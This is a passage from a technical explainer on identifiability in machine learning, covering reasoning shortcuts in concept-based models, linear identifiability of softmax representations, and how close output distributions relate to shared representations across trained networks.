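in every scene. The empty scene forces a(0) = b(0) = 0. The scene with only a pedestrian then forces a(1) = 1, and the scene with only a red light forces b(1) = 1. The correct map is the only one left, even with the stop rule alone. But this argument uses the scene with only a red light. If every red light in the training data came with a pedestrian, b(1) could be 0 or 1, and two maps would remain. Someone also has to divide the image correctly beforehand, which requires some knowledge of where the concepts are.

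In 2023 experiments by Marconato and colleagues, separating the concepts in this way reduced the share of runs with shortcuts to zero on both tasks. Separation does not eliminate shortcuts for every rule. If the label indicates whether two bits differ, an extractor that flips both bits still gets every label right.

When separate extraction does suffice, it can also give a guarantee for imperfect models. Wang and colleagues proved one in 2023 for inputs made of k similar parts, such as k digits, that all go through the same extractor. As Marconato and colleagues explain in the 2026 survey, the rule must give different labels to any two inputs that each repeat a single concept, such as (4, 4) and (7, 7). The share of wrong concepts is then at most on the order of the label error to the power 1/k. With two digits, for example, if the extractor reads a fraction q of the 4s as 7s, then about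 q² of the (4, 4) pairs become (7, 7) and get the wrong sum, so a small label error limits q only through its square. Ignoring constants, a label error of 1 in 10,000 allows a concept error of 1 in 100 with two digits and about 40% with ten.

Addition also shows how much depends on which examples are in the training data. In one case from the survey, the training set has only images of a 4 and a 5 with the label 9, and images of a 3 and a 2 with the label 5. Ten pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 readings of the four images fit. Adding two more examples, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, leaves only the correct reading. The first determines the 5, the labels 9 and 8 then determine the 4 and the 3, and the 3 determines the 2.

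Another option is to keep the two original examples and ask for the product as well as the sum. Four readings still fit, because neither sums nor products depend on order and the extractor can still exchange 4 with 5, or 2 with 3. Marconato and colleagues say that this combination rules out every shortcut, which is slightly too strong. Their 2023 experiment tested it on a different small set of digit pairs. They measured concepts with the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 100% for perfect predictions. Training on sums alone gave about 0%, training on products alone gave between 38% and 78%, and training on both gave at least 98% for all three methods. A separate theory of sparse tasks addresses how many tasks are needed in general.

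Concept supervision is the most direct remedy, but partial labels remove only part of the ambiguity. In the driving example, labelling the pedestrians in every image leaves the same four maps as the ambulance task. Labelling both concepts in only one of the three kinds of stop scene still leaves 3 × 3 = 9 maps. With an unrestricted extractor, the labels have to cover every ambiguous combination, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of concepts. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) proposes tying each concept to just a few labelled examples and classifying new inputs by their similarity to those examples. According to the survey, this can remove as many shortcuts as full concept labels if the concepts form separate clusters in the network's representation.

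A reconstruction penalty needs no concept labels. It requires a second network to redraw the input from the extracted concepts, which is hard if different scenes produce the same concepts. In the driving example, this rules out every map that merges two scenes and leaves the 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 maps that only permute the three stop scenes. Five of these are still wrong, including the one that swaps pedestrians and red lights.

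The remedies were less reliable in the 2023 experiments when training covered few combinations. In one test, the model saw only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, each with both digits even or both odd. Even with separate extraction, none of the other remedies was enough on its own. Concept labels alone gave concept scores of 0.1%, 21.5% and 0.2% for the three methods. Adding a term that pushes the model to use all concept values equally raised the scores to 88.0%, 41.5% and 98.6%.

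Marconato and colleagues also used real driving scenes, with 21 yes-or-no concepts and four possible actions. Trained on actions alone, the model scored 71.4% on actions and 39.4% on concepts. Adding concept labels raised its concept score to 60.5% but lowered its action score to 68.2%. An extractor trained only on concept labels did no better on concepts, at 60.3%, so many of the remaining errors are probably due to difficult images or poor annotations, which Marconato and colleagues found for left turns. Three years later, the survey listed four remedies tried on this task, including concept labels and the method based on similar examples. None had removed all the shortcuts.

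### When the model learns the rule too

Most networks learn the head along with the representation instead of being given a rule for computing the label, so errors in one can compensate for errors in the other. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, call the result a joint reasoning shortcut. They study models that predict discrete concepts and then compute the label from them with a simple learned head.

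In their main example, the input is two images of handwritten digits, and the label says whether the sum is odd. Suppose the training data contain pairs of two even digits, pairs of two odd digits, and pairs with an odd digit followed by an even one. The model can reduce each digit to a bit, 0 for even and 1 for odd, and subtract the second bit from the first. This gives 0 for the first two kinds of pair and 1 for the third, so the model predicts every training label correctly even though it has learned neither the digits nor addition. An even digit followed by an odd one gives −1 instead of 1.

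Without a given rule, the concepts also have no names. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore accept any solution in which each learned concept matches one true concept, up to a renaming of its values, and the head undoes the renaming. Let α be the map from true to learned concepts, β the learned head and β* the true rule. If α and β are both deterministic, the number of joint shortcuts is

(number of pairs (α, β) with β(α(g)) = β*(g) for every g in the training data) − C,

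where g is a vector of true concepts and C is the number of acceptable pairs. To find C, multiply the number of ways to rename the values of each concept by the number of ways to reorder concepts that have equally many values.

The driving example is small enough to count by hand. Let m be the number of learned pairs that the head labels "go". There are C(4, m) ways to choose them, where C(4, m) is the number of ways to pick m things from four. The single "go" scene can take any of these m readings, and each of the three "stop" scenes can take any of the other 4 − m. Adding up the cases m = 1, 2 and 3 gives

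4 × 1 × 27 + 6 × 2 × 8 + 4 × 3 × 1 = 216.

There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 acceptable pairs, because each concept's two values can be swapped and the two concepts can be exchanged. Excluding these pairs leaves 208 joint shortcuts, compared with 26 ordinary ones when the rule was given. The gap widens quickly in larger problems. For digit parity with only a few possible digits, Bortolotti and colleagues counted 63 ordinary shortcuts and about 111,000 joint ones. At the largest size they tried, they estimated about 262,000 ordinary shortcuts and 5 × 10²⁰ joint ones.

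They also proved that if the number of deterministic joint shortcuts is zero, every model that fits the labels optimally has acceptable concepts and an acceptable head. The theorem assumes that the input determines the true concepts and that the true concepts determine the label. It also assumes that when two concept vectors lead to different labels, splitting probability between them doesn't make any label more likely than putting all the probability on one of them would. Without this last assumption, removing the deterministic shortcuts might leave others in which the extractor spreads probability over several concept vectors.

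Bortolotti and colleagues used three tasks to train several models that learn the rule. All models processed each digit or object separately. In the third task, Clevr, the images show simple three-dimensional objects, and a logical formula about their shape, size, colour and material determines the class. The table gives the range of average F1 scores across models, where 1 is perfect. The researchers scored the head by giving it the true concepts, reordered to match the learned ones.

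| Task | Joint shortcuts | Labels | Concepts | Head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | none | 0.76–0.98 | 0.80–0.99 | 0.67–1.00 |
| Parity of the sum | many | 0.90–0.99 | 0.07–0.49 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Clevr | many | 0.99 | 0.19–0.22 | 0.01 |

The results broadly follow the theory. The models mostly recovered the digits in tasks without shortcuts, but combined high label scores with poor concepts in tasks that had them. A model given the correct rule still scored only 0.43 on concepts in the parity task and 0.25 in Clevr. On parity, two of the models used about two of the ten digit values, as expected if they had reduced each digit to odd or even. This fits a general tendency of training to produce simple solutions.

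The theorem covers only models that fit the labels optimally, so a model with a good label score can still have the wrong concepts, even on a task without shortcuts. On the sum task, one model scored 0.98 on labels, 0.99 on concepts and 1.00 on the head. When Bortolotti and colleagues removed a small training term that encouraged varied concept values, the label score stayed at 0.98, but the concept score fell to 0.74 and the head score to 0.37.

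### How well the remedies work for joint shortcuts

Bortolotti and colleagues tested concept labels on the version of the parity task where an even digit never comes before an odd one in training. Without extra supervision, the model scored 0.99 on labels for the kinds of pair it had seen and 0.01 for the missing kind. Training the head directly on true concepts and their labels did not change either score. Such training can correct the head, but the extractor may still supply the wrong concepts.

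Full concept labels raised the score on the missing combinations to 0.40. They fix the extractor, but the head can still learn any rule that fits the combinations in the training data. Only combining the two kinds of supervision raised the score to 0.97. Even then, the head scored only 0.69 on the missing combinations when it received the true concepts, with large differences between runs. The experiment also clearly shows underspecification, since four versions of the model scored at least 0.97 on familiar data but between 0.01 and 0.97 on unfamiliar data.

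On the full parity task, adding more concept labels improved every measure. Three remedies that need no labels, namely reconstruction, contrastive learning and a push towards varied concept values, didn't improve the concepts or the head, alone or combined. Contrastive learning did stop the model from merging digits, according to a measure of how many concept values it used. But a model can use all ten values without reserving one for each digit, for example by reading some 4s as 2 and others as 8.

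The failure of reconstruction is surprising because, in theory, it should help more here than when the rule is given. If the same extractor reads both digits and the training data contain every pair, any one-to-one reading of the digits is a renaming that a learned head can undo. Reconstruction would therefore remove every deterministic joint shortcut if it forced different digits to have different readings. It may fail to do so because the network that redraws the image also receives unlabelled variables meant for handwriting style. If these variables encode which digit it is, the network can redraw a 7 even when the concept records only that the digit is odd. The theoretical result for reconstruction assumes that concepts and style stay separate, which training does not enforce.

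Bortolotti and colleagues discuss training on several tasks as another remedy but report no experiments with it. The strong results for sums and products came from models that already had the rules. If the model instead learns a separate head for each task, each new head can compensate for wrong concepts, so adding tasks won't necessarily bring the same gain.

### Does it matter if the labels are right?

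A user who needs only correct labels on familiar kinds of input may reasonably ignore shortcuts, as Marconato and colleagues accept in their survey. By definition, a shortcut does not reduce accuracy on such inputs. Many neuro-symbolic systems also guarantee that the label follows from the predicted concepts under the rule, and this guarantee holds even when the model uses a shortcut. Removing shortcuts can even lower task performance. In the 2023 driving experiment, concept labels reduced the score on actions by about three percentage points.

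The argument no longer applies when someone uses the concepts for anything else. A car that reports pedestrians as red lights will stop correctly but give a false explanation. A formal check may prove that the car always stops when its pedestrian concept is active, without showing anything about how it responds to actual pedestrians. And if engineers reuse the extractor in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will treat pedestrians as red lights it can ignore.

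The user also needs to know that future inputs will resemble the training data, which the labels can't show. In the parity experiment, a model that scored 0.99 scored only 0.01 on a kind of pair it had never seen. When concept labels aren't available, the survey suggests training several models and comparing their concepts on the same inputs. If models that fit the labels perfectly disagree on the concepts, the task has shortcuts. Agreement is weaker evidence that it has none, because the models may all have learned the same shortcut.

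## When do labels fix a representation up to a linear map?

We can learn little about a model's concepts from its correct labels alone, as the 26 shortcuts in the driving example showed. But most classifiers compute a probability for every label, including the wrong ones. If the head is simple and there are enough labels, these probabilities determine the network's last layer up to an invertible linear map. This is called linear identifiability.

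### Equal probabilities give equal ratios

Roeder and colleagues proved this for the heads described earlier, which score each label y by the inner product of f(x) with a stored vector g(y). The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all labels y′. Let M be the number of coordinates in f(x). Suppose that another model, with representation f′ and label vectors g′, gives every label the same probability on every input. Take two labels a and b, divide the probability of a by that of b, and take the logarithm. The sum cancels, so the log-ratio in each model is an inner product, and the two inner products must be equal:

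f′(x)·(g′(a) − g′(b)) = f(x)·(g(a) − g(b)).

This is one linear equation for the M coordinates of f′(x), and M pairs of labels give M equations. Let the columns of the matrices L and L′ hold the differences between label vectors for these pairs. Then

L′ᵀ f′(x) = Lᵀ f(x), and so f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹ Lᵀ f(x) = A f(x).

The matrix A depends only on the label vectors, so it is the same for every input. The two networks may compute their representations in different ways, but the representations can differ only by this linear map.

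The last step works only if L and L′ are invertible, which means that the M differences are linearly independent. This is the theorem's diversity condition. Since K labels give at most K − 1 independent differences, a representation with M dimensions needs at least M + 1 labels. Roeder and colleagues consider the condition mild for neural networks, because random initial weights almost never produce dependent differences when there are enough labels. This argument is more convincing for the start of training than for the end, since training could push the label vectors towards fewer directions.

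### Three classes and two classes

Take a representation with two dimensions and three labels, cat, dog and fox, with vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The coordinates of f(x) are then the log-ratios of dog to cat and of fox to cat. If a photograph gets probabilities of 20% for cat and 40% each for dog and fox, both coordinates are log 2, or about 0.69. Now suppose another model uses the vectors (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). To give the same probabilities, it must satisfy

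f′₁ + f′₂ = f₁ and f′₁ − f′₂ = f₂,

which means that f′₁ = (f₁ + f₂)/2 and f′₂ = (f₁ − f₂)/2. The photograph's new coordinates are 0.69 and 0. Once we know the label vectors, the probabilities leave no freedom at all.

If we remove the fox, only one equation remains. With cat at (0, 0) and dog at (1, 0), the log-ratio of dog to cat is f₁. The head multiplies f₂ by zero for both labels, so f₂ can be any function of the input, such as the photograph's brightness or the dog's breed. Other label vectors would still give only one equation, because two labels have only one difference vector.

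*Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (2026) proves that, with K labels and an M-dimensional representation, the label probabilities fix at most K − 1 directions, or all M if M is smaller. Changes in any other direction do not affect the output.

The number of outputs a model has limits how much of its representation outcome supervision can fix. If a grading model outputs only the probabilities of "pass" and "fail", its last layer may have thousands of dimensions, but those outputs can fix only one direction in it. That direction holds the log-odds of a pass, which anyone can already calculate from the output. Language models have far more outputs. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 768 dimensions and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so its next-token probabilities can in principle fix all 768. A vocabulary of that size would also be enough for several thousand dimensions.

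The advantage doesn't carry over to a language model that learns from pass/fail rewards, because many different distributions over tokens can earn the same reward.

### Do trained networks agree up to a linear map?

Roeder and colleagues tested the theorem with canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear transformations that make two representations as correlated as possible. If one representation is an invertible linear map of the other, the mean correlation is 1.

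The first experiment was a simulation that met all the assumptions. The inputs were points in a plane, the representation had two dimensions, and there were 18 classes. A previously trained network supplied the labels, so an exact fit was possible. The representations of two networks with different random starting weights became linearly related, apart from small errors, after about 4,000 training steps.

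They ran a harder test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The network was given a patch from the top half of an image and had to pick the matching patch from the bottom half. Linear similarity between pairs of models rose during training and was higher with more data or wider networks. They also compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The last layers were much more similar across models than any of the three earlier layers tested. This fits the theorem, which focuses on the last layer, but the original theorem requires both representations to have the same number of dimensions, and the four models' representations had different numbers.

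### From agreement to the true factors

Roeder and colleagues' theorem establishes only statistical identifiability. A link to the true latent factors requires assumptions about how the data arise.

*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) supplies such assumptions. The true factors z form a point on a sphere in d dimensions. Each class c has a centre v_c on the sphere, and its members cluster around that centre with a density proportional to exp(κ v_c·z), so a larger κ makes the clusters tighter. All classes are equally common, and the differences between their centres span all d dimensions, which requires at least d + 1 classes. A continuous, one-to-one function maps z to the observed input.

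Under these assumptions, Bayes' rule gives the true probability of class c:

P(c | z) = exp(κ v_c·z) / Σ exp(κ v_c′·z).

This has the same form as the softmax model, with z as the representation and κ v_c as the label vectors, so we can put the true factors in place of the second model in Roeder and colleagues' proof. Cross-entropy, the standard training loss for classifiers, is lowest when the network reproduces the true probabilities exactly. The representation of a network that reaches this minimum must therefore be a linear map of z.

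Only the true class centres have to meet the diversity condition, because the network's label vectors then meet it automatically. If the label vectors didn't, the network's class probabilities would depend only on a continuous map from the sphere into fewer than d dimensions. Any such map sends some pair of opposite points to the same place, so the network would give both points the same class probabilities, although their true probabilities differ.

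Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge that classes in real data are rarely equally common. A head with a separate offset for each class should account for this, since unequal frequencies only add a constant to each log-ratio. In their simulations, the shape of the clusters mattered more. The table gives the share of variance in the true factors that a linear map from the learned representation explained on new data.

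| Factors | Classes | Clusters | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | as assumed, κ = 10 | 97.5% |
| 5 | 100 | as assumed, κ = 10 | 99.8% |
| 10 | 100 | as assumed, κ = 10 | 97.2% |
| 20 | 100 | as assumed, κ = 10 | 82.1% |
| 5 | 100 | as assumed, κ = 50 | 65.5% |
| 5 | 100 | normal distribution | 99.6% |
| 5 | 100 | Laplace distribution | 85.4% |

The normal distribution violates the assumptions but doesn't hurt recovery, probably because the log-ratio of two equally wide normal clusters is still a linear function of z, since the squared terms cancel. A Laplace distribution has a sharp peak and heavier tails, and its log-ratios have kinks that no linear function can reproduce. Reizinger and colleagues attributed the poorer recovery to the tails, and found that recovery improved when they cut them off.

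Tight clusters cause a different problem. With κ = 50 the theorem's assumptions hold, but the classes hardly overlap, so a network can come close to the lowest possible loss with a crude representation. The training signal is then too weak to refine it. The theorem describes only the exact minimum, so it does not rule out a crude representation at a slightly higher loss.

### Labels without meaning

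The class labels in this theorem need not match categories a person would recognise. DIET, a method that Ibrahim, Klindt and Balestriero introduced in 2024, gives every training example its own label. Slightly altered copies of an example, such as crops of one photograph, keep its label, and the network learns to identify which example each copy came from. Reizinger and colleagues proved that DIET also recovers the factors up to a linear map if the examples belong to hidden clusters of the same kind. In a simulation with five factors, 100 clusters and 1,000 examples, a linear map explained about 99% of the variance in the factors, although training used no cluster labels.

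Reizinger and colleagues conclude that an "(almost) arbitrary" classification task is enough, provided the labels depend on the factors in enough different ways. With only 10 clusters, DIET recovered 10 or 20 factors very poorly, as expected from the requirement of d + 1 classes for d factors. Completely random labels would not work either. Recovery barely suffered when the researchers randomized up to 80% of the labels, but it fell substantially when they randomized all of them.

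Contrary to their explanation for this robustness, evenly spread noise changes the best scores for the classes. It preserves the ranking of the classes but shrinks the ratios between their probabilities. Suppose there are 100 classes and 80% of the labels are random. A class with a true probability of 0.9 then appears with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.008 = 0.188, and a class with a true probability of 0.001 appears with probability 0.0082. The ratio between them shrinks from 900 to about 23, and ratios between other classes shrink by different factors. The log-ratios are therefore no longer linear in z, so the theorem does not explain why recovery still works despite the noise.

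### Factors that the labels cannot have fixed

Reizinger and colleagues also trained networks to classify the object in images whose factors are known. They then tried to predict the other factors from each network's 512-dimensional representation. The table shows the correlation between predicted and true values on some of the data sets for a convolutional network, a standard architecture for images.

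| Data set | Factor | From raw pixels | From the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites (flat shapes) | horizontal position | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Shapes 3D | object size | 0.21 | 0.99 |
| Shapes 3D | viewing angle | 0.04 | 0.93 |
| MPI 3D (photographs of a robot arm) | horizontal position | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| Cars 3D | camera elevation | 0.15 | 0.78 |

These results are impressive for networks trained only to name categories, but the theorem can't explain all of them. The dSprites images show just three shapes, so their labels fix at most two directions of the representation. A shape's label doesn't depend on its position in the image, so a perfect classifier's output contains no information about position. The network could have discarded or distorted position and still classified every shape correctly, but it did neither. The cause must be the architecture, the images or the training process,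 so these results are better evidence about inductive bias than about identifiability.

Reizinger and colleagues also tested networks on real photographs. They used ImageNet-X, which adds human judgements on 17 factors, such as pose and brightness, to photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. For two networks trained on the ImageNet labels, they tested whether a linear classifier could read each factor from the second-to-last layer. In most cases accuracy was significantly above the 50% expected from guessing, even with a stricter significance threshold to allow for 85 comparisons. A few factors, including brightness, were also readable from an untrained network or from the pixels.

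With 1,000 classes, the labels can fix at most 999 directions. That could cover the 768 dimensions of one network, a vision transformer, but not the 2,048 of the other, a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 still gave slightly better results, and Reizinger and colleagues suggest that its larger representation may have helped. They caution that the 17 factors are probably not the photographs' true latent factors. Accuracy above chance is also a much weaker finding than recovering the factors up to a linear map.

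### What equivalent language models share

Having many labels, as language models do, does not guarantee diversity. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two dimensions and three tokens, the minimum diversity requires. The token vectors are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1), so all their differences lie along the second axis. The first coordinate of f(x) adds the same amount to every token's score, which cancels in the softmax. A model can therefore add a cosine wave to that coordinate without changing any probability, and the new representation is no longer a linear map of the old one.

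Their main theorem covers the case where diversity fails. Two models give the same next-token probabilities exactly when the parts of their representations that affect those probabilities differ by an invertible linear map, and so do the corresponding parts of their token vectors. The parts that don't affect the probabilities can differ in any way. The theorem also applies to models with representations of different sizes, because the number of directions that affect the output must still be the same in both.

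Marconato and colleagues use this to ask which linear patterns are shared by all language models with the same next-token probabilities. For example, suppose a model reads a passage followed by "Is the text written in English?", and the relevant part of its representation of the passage and question together is a fixed linear function of its representation of the passage alone, plus a constant. A linear probe on the representation of the passage alone can then predict how likely the model is to answer "yes" rather than "no". If the directions involved all affect next-token probabilities, either every model with the same probabilities has this pattern or none does.

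Another familiar pattern is that the vector from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the vector from "lucky" to "luckiest". Among the directions that affect the output, this holds exactly when

log [p(easy)/p(easiest)] = β log [p(lucky)/p(luckiest)]

after every possible text, with the same nonzero constant β. The pattern is therefore a regularity in the model's predictions, and every model with those predictions must have it. Outside those directions, the vectors could point anywhere.

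Yet researchers often find such parallels when they plot whole vectors, including the parts that the output does not constrain. Marconato and colleagues suggest two explanations. The models may happen to satisfy the diversity condition, in which case there are no unconstrained parts, or something else about training may keep those parts from disrupting the parallels. Their theorem shows only that equivalent models share these patterns, not why the patterns arise.

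### Three demands on the evidence

These theorems concern only the last layer before the softmax, and *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) notes that its own analysis is limited to that layer. The proof shows that if the diversity condition holds, f(x) is a linear function of the log-ratios of the label probabilities, so the last layer contains the same information as the model's output. Concepts that the network uses in earlier layers and then discards may be missing from it.

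Nelson and colleagues extend the analysis to earlier layers. In their result, the constraint on an earlier layer depends on how much the later layers stretch or compress small differences. If the later layers compress a distinction almost to nothing, it barely affects the output, so the output cannot fix how the earlier layer represents it.

The theorems also require the full probability distribution on every input. In the example with the cat, the dog and the fox, the three scores are 0, f₁ and f₂. Another model with the representation (f₁³, f₂³) and the same label vectors ranks the three labels in the same order on every input, because cubing preserves order and maps zero to zero. An overseer who sees only the top answer cannot tell the two models apart, although their representations differ by a nonlinear map. *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* points out that the complete list of probabilities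 determines the relevant part of the representation, but a single value of the loss, which is an average, may not.

The theorem also doesn't apply when each input has exactly one possible label. The ideal probabilities are then 0 and 1, which a softmax can approach but never reach, so no best model exists. Marconato and colleagues note a similar mismatch for text, where some sequences never occur but a language model gives every sequence a positive probability. Two models with nearly equal distributions can also have very different representations, as *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) shows by constructing such pairs.

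The equation f′(x) = A f(x) holds only for inputs on which the two models agree. The two gas alarms may agree on every record from the sealed tank, but once the valve sticks open, their probabilities differ and the theorem no longer gives a linear map between their representations.

### What a linear ambiguity costs

Even when every condition holds, single coordinates may still mix several concepts. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) connects this mixing to polysemanticity, in which single units in a network tend to respond to combinations of concepts. Separating the concepts requires more information. One option is to label examples of each concept and fit a probe, which in the smallest GPT-2 means estimating 768 weights per concept. Another is to assume that each task depends on only a few concepts, which can sometimes identify the right axes.

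A successful probe still does not show how to edit a concept. In the earlier representation (t + p, t + 2p), t is temperature and p is pressure. Twice the first coordinate minus the second equals t, so the temperature probe's weights are (2, −1). Adding (2, −1) to the representation would raise t by 5 units but also lower p by 3. To raise t by one unit without changing p, an engineer must add (1, 1), and finding that direction requires knowing how the representation encodes pressure as well.

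## Do nearly optimal or separately trained models share a representation?

Linear identifiability holds for two models that give every label exactly the same probability on every input, which separately trained networks almost never do. When their probabilities are only nearly equal, whether a linear map approximately relates their representations depends on how we measure the difference between the probabilities.

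### Close outputs, different representations

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of how much two models' output probabilities differ. It is the average logarithm of the ratio of the first model's probability for an output to the second model's, with inputs drawn from the data and outputs drawn from the first model's probabilities for each input. Cross-entropy training reduces the KL divergence between the true distribution and the model's, so a nearly optimal model is one with a small divergence from the true distribution.

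Since the draws follow the first model's probabilities, outputs that are very unlikely under that model hardly affect the average. But they affect the representation a lot, because it depends on the logarithms of probability ratios. Suppose one model gives a photograph 99.99% for cat, 0.009% for dog and 0.001% for fox, and another model swaps the dog and fox figures. The divergence is only about 0.0002. If the representation's two coordinates are the log-ratios of dog to cat and of fox to cat, as in the earlier example, they change from (−9.3, −11.5) to (−11.5, −9.3).

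*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* proves that two models can have output distributions with arbitrarily small divergence while their representations are far from any linear map of each other. The construction starts with a model whose label vectors have the same length ρ but different directions. Each input's representation is closer in direction to its own label's vector than to any other label's. The second model is made by permuting the label vectors and moving each input's representation with its label's vector, so that the representation keeps its length and its angle to that vector.

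An example with four labels in two dimensions shows why this works. In the first model, the vector for cat points north, dog east, truck south and ship west, and the model represents each picture as a vector of length 1 in the direction of its label. The second model swaps the directions for dog and truck. A linear map sends opposite points to opposite points. Cats and trucks are opposite in the first model but at right angles in the second, so no linear map relates the two representations.

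For a picture of a cat, the first model's scores are ρ for cat, 0 for dog and ship, and −ρ for truck. The second model swaps the scores for dog and truck. As ρ grows, the probability of cat approaches 1 in both models, and their predictions differ only on labels with almost no probability. At ρ = 10, both give the correct label a probability of 99.99%, and the divergence between them is about 0.0005. At ρ = 20, the divergence is about 0.00000004. Only the label vectors have grown, so the representations are the same as before.

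In a simulation of such pairs, the researchers raised ρ from 3 to 18. The divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 for a perfect linear relation, never exceeded 0.001. They also proved that if each input has only one label, two models can both come arbitrarily close to zero training loss and still have representations that are far from linearly related.

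To see whether ordinary training produces anything similar, they repeatedly trained a classifier with a two-dimensional representation on CIFAR-10. Each label formed a cluster, and trucks were consistently next to automobiles. But in one run the trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another between automobiles and horses. These two runs had nearly equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55.

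So equal performance does not guarantee equal representations. The experiment is weaker evidence for the theorem, because the divergence between the two runs was about 1.1, higher than for any pair in the simulation. Two dimensions are also very few for ten classes, and most networks use far more.

### Counting the unlikely labels

The researchers then defined a distance between output distributions that does limit how far the representations can differ. It compares the two models' log-probabilities, so unlikely labels count as much as likely ones. It rescales the log-probabilities according to how much each model's log-ratios vary, then takes the largest discrepancy over labels and inputs. If this distance is at most ε and the representations have M dimensions, their dissimilarity is at most 2Mε, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the simulated pairs, the distance stayed at about 1.32 while the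 KL divergence fell almost to zero.

The result is hard to use because it guarantees nothing unless ε is below 1/(2M), where M is the dimension of the representation. The threshold is 0.25 for a two-dimensional representation, and the CIFAR-10 pair had an ε of 1.55. For the smallest GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions, the threshold is about 0.0007.

Larger networks may come closer to sharing a representation. The researchers trained 20 networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units per layer, to classify points in a plane, and kept those with over 90% accuracy. Wider networks had more similar representations, and their output distributions were closer to each other under the new distance. Both measures also varied less between pairs of wider networks.

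*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* uses a simpler distance, the root-mean-square difference between the two models' scores, after shifting the scores for each input so that they add up to zero. A small distance again guarantees a nearly linear relation. The KL divergence limits this distance only if no label's probability ever falls below some τ > 0:

(score distance)² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) × KL divergence.

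For a language model with 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the factor in front of the divergence is at least 23 million. Even a divergence of 0.0001 would allow a squared distance of more than 2,300.

This affects distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. In one experiment, the teacher learned to recognise 33 classes of birds and 33 attributes, such as crest colour, from synthetic images. Some students then learned to minimise the KL divergence from the teacher's class probabilities, and others to match its scores. Linear probes tested how well each representation encoded the attributes.

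| Model | Accuracy on classes | Accuracy on attributes | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student trained on scores | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

Guessing would give about 0.03 on attributes, so the first student lost nearly all the attributes that a linear probe could read from the teacher, even though it classified birds slightly better than the teacher did.

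The objective is probably only part of the explanation. The students trained on scores also reached a lower KL divergence than the students trained to minimise it, so the students trained on KL divergence had stopped well short of the optimum. A drawback of matching scores is that the student also copies any noise in the teacher's scores for unlikely labels.

### Earlier layers

The results so far concern the last layer. Nelson and colleagues proved a result for earlier layers that allows small differences between representations, but it still assumes that every optimal run computes the same outputs. They call a representation nearly identifiable if the versions learned in any two optimal runs agree to within ε after some simple transformation.

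Let f be the part of the network up to the layer of interest, and g the part after it. Suppose g never stretches or shrinks a small distance by more than a factor of 1 + L. Then 1 + L is a bi-Lipschitz constant of g, and a constant of 1 means that g preserves distances. If a second run has parts f′ and g′ and the same outputs, then g(f(x)) = g′(f′(x)). We can therefore get from f(x) to f′(x) by applying g and then undoing g′. Each step changes distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, so the two together change them by at most (1 + L)² = 1 + 2L + L². A map that nearly preserves distances is close to a rigid one, meaning a rotation, possibly with a reflection and a shift. The theorem bounds the remaining error by

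ε = c Δ √(2L + L²),

where c and Δ do not depend on the model. The square root makes the condition strict. With a distortion of 1%, the bound is already 14% of cΔ, and with 10% it is 46%.

If the later layers map two different values of the representation to the same output, no finite constant exists. The theorem therefore can't help with a classifier whose later layers discard the difference between two breeds of dog. It suits autoencoders better, because they have to keep enough detail to rebuild the input. Nelson and colleagues admit that the constant is hard to measure in real networks, but argue that common training techniques push networks towards preserving distances. In small autoencoders trained on handwritten digits, where they could control the constant, representations from pairs of runs matched better when the constant was smaller.

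A rotation still mixes the coordinates, so Nelson and colleagues remove it with linear ICA. They first rescale the representation to make its coordinates uncorrelated with equal variance, which reduces any linear ambiguity to a rotation. They then use ICA to find the axes along which the data are least Gaussian. Since the rescaled representations from two runs are nearly rotations of each other, ICA should find nearly the same axes in both, up to order and sign. Linear ICA fails if the data are Gaussian.

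Nelson and colleagues tested this on pairs of independently trained models, including masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of images. The table gives the average mismatch as a share of the diameter of the representation space. They used matching inputs to fit the rigid and linear maps, but not for ICA.

| Pair of models | Reordering only | Best rigid map | Best linear map | ICA |
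|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M (language) | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Masked autoencoders (images) | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.145 |
| ResNet-18 (image classification) | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 |

ICA achieved 59% of the best rigid map's improvement for the autoencoders, but only 25% for the language models. Nelson and colleagues call the linear match between language models excellent. That seems generous, because the error was 13%, more than three times the autoencoders' error, and the exact theorem for the last layer predicts no error.

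Recovering the true factors requires more assumptions. The factors must be independent and non-Gaussian, the autoencoder must reconstruct its input perfectly, and the process that turns factors into data must roughly preserve distances. A white square sliding across a black image meets the last condition because every step changes the same number of pixels. If the square can also grow, the condition holds only approximately, since moving a larger square changes more pixels.

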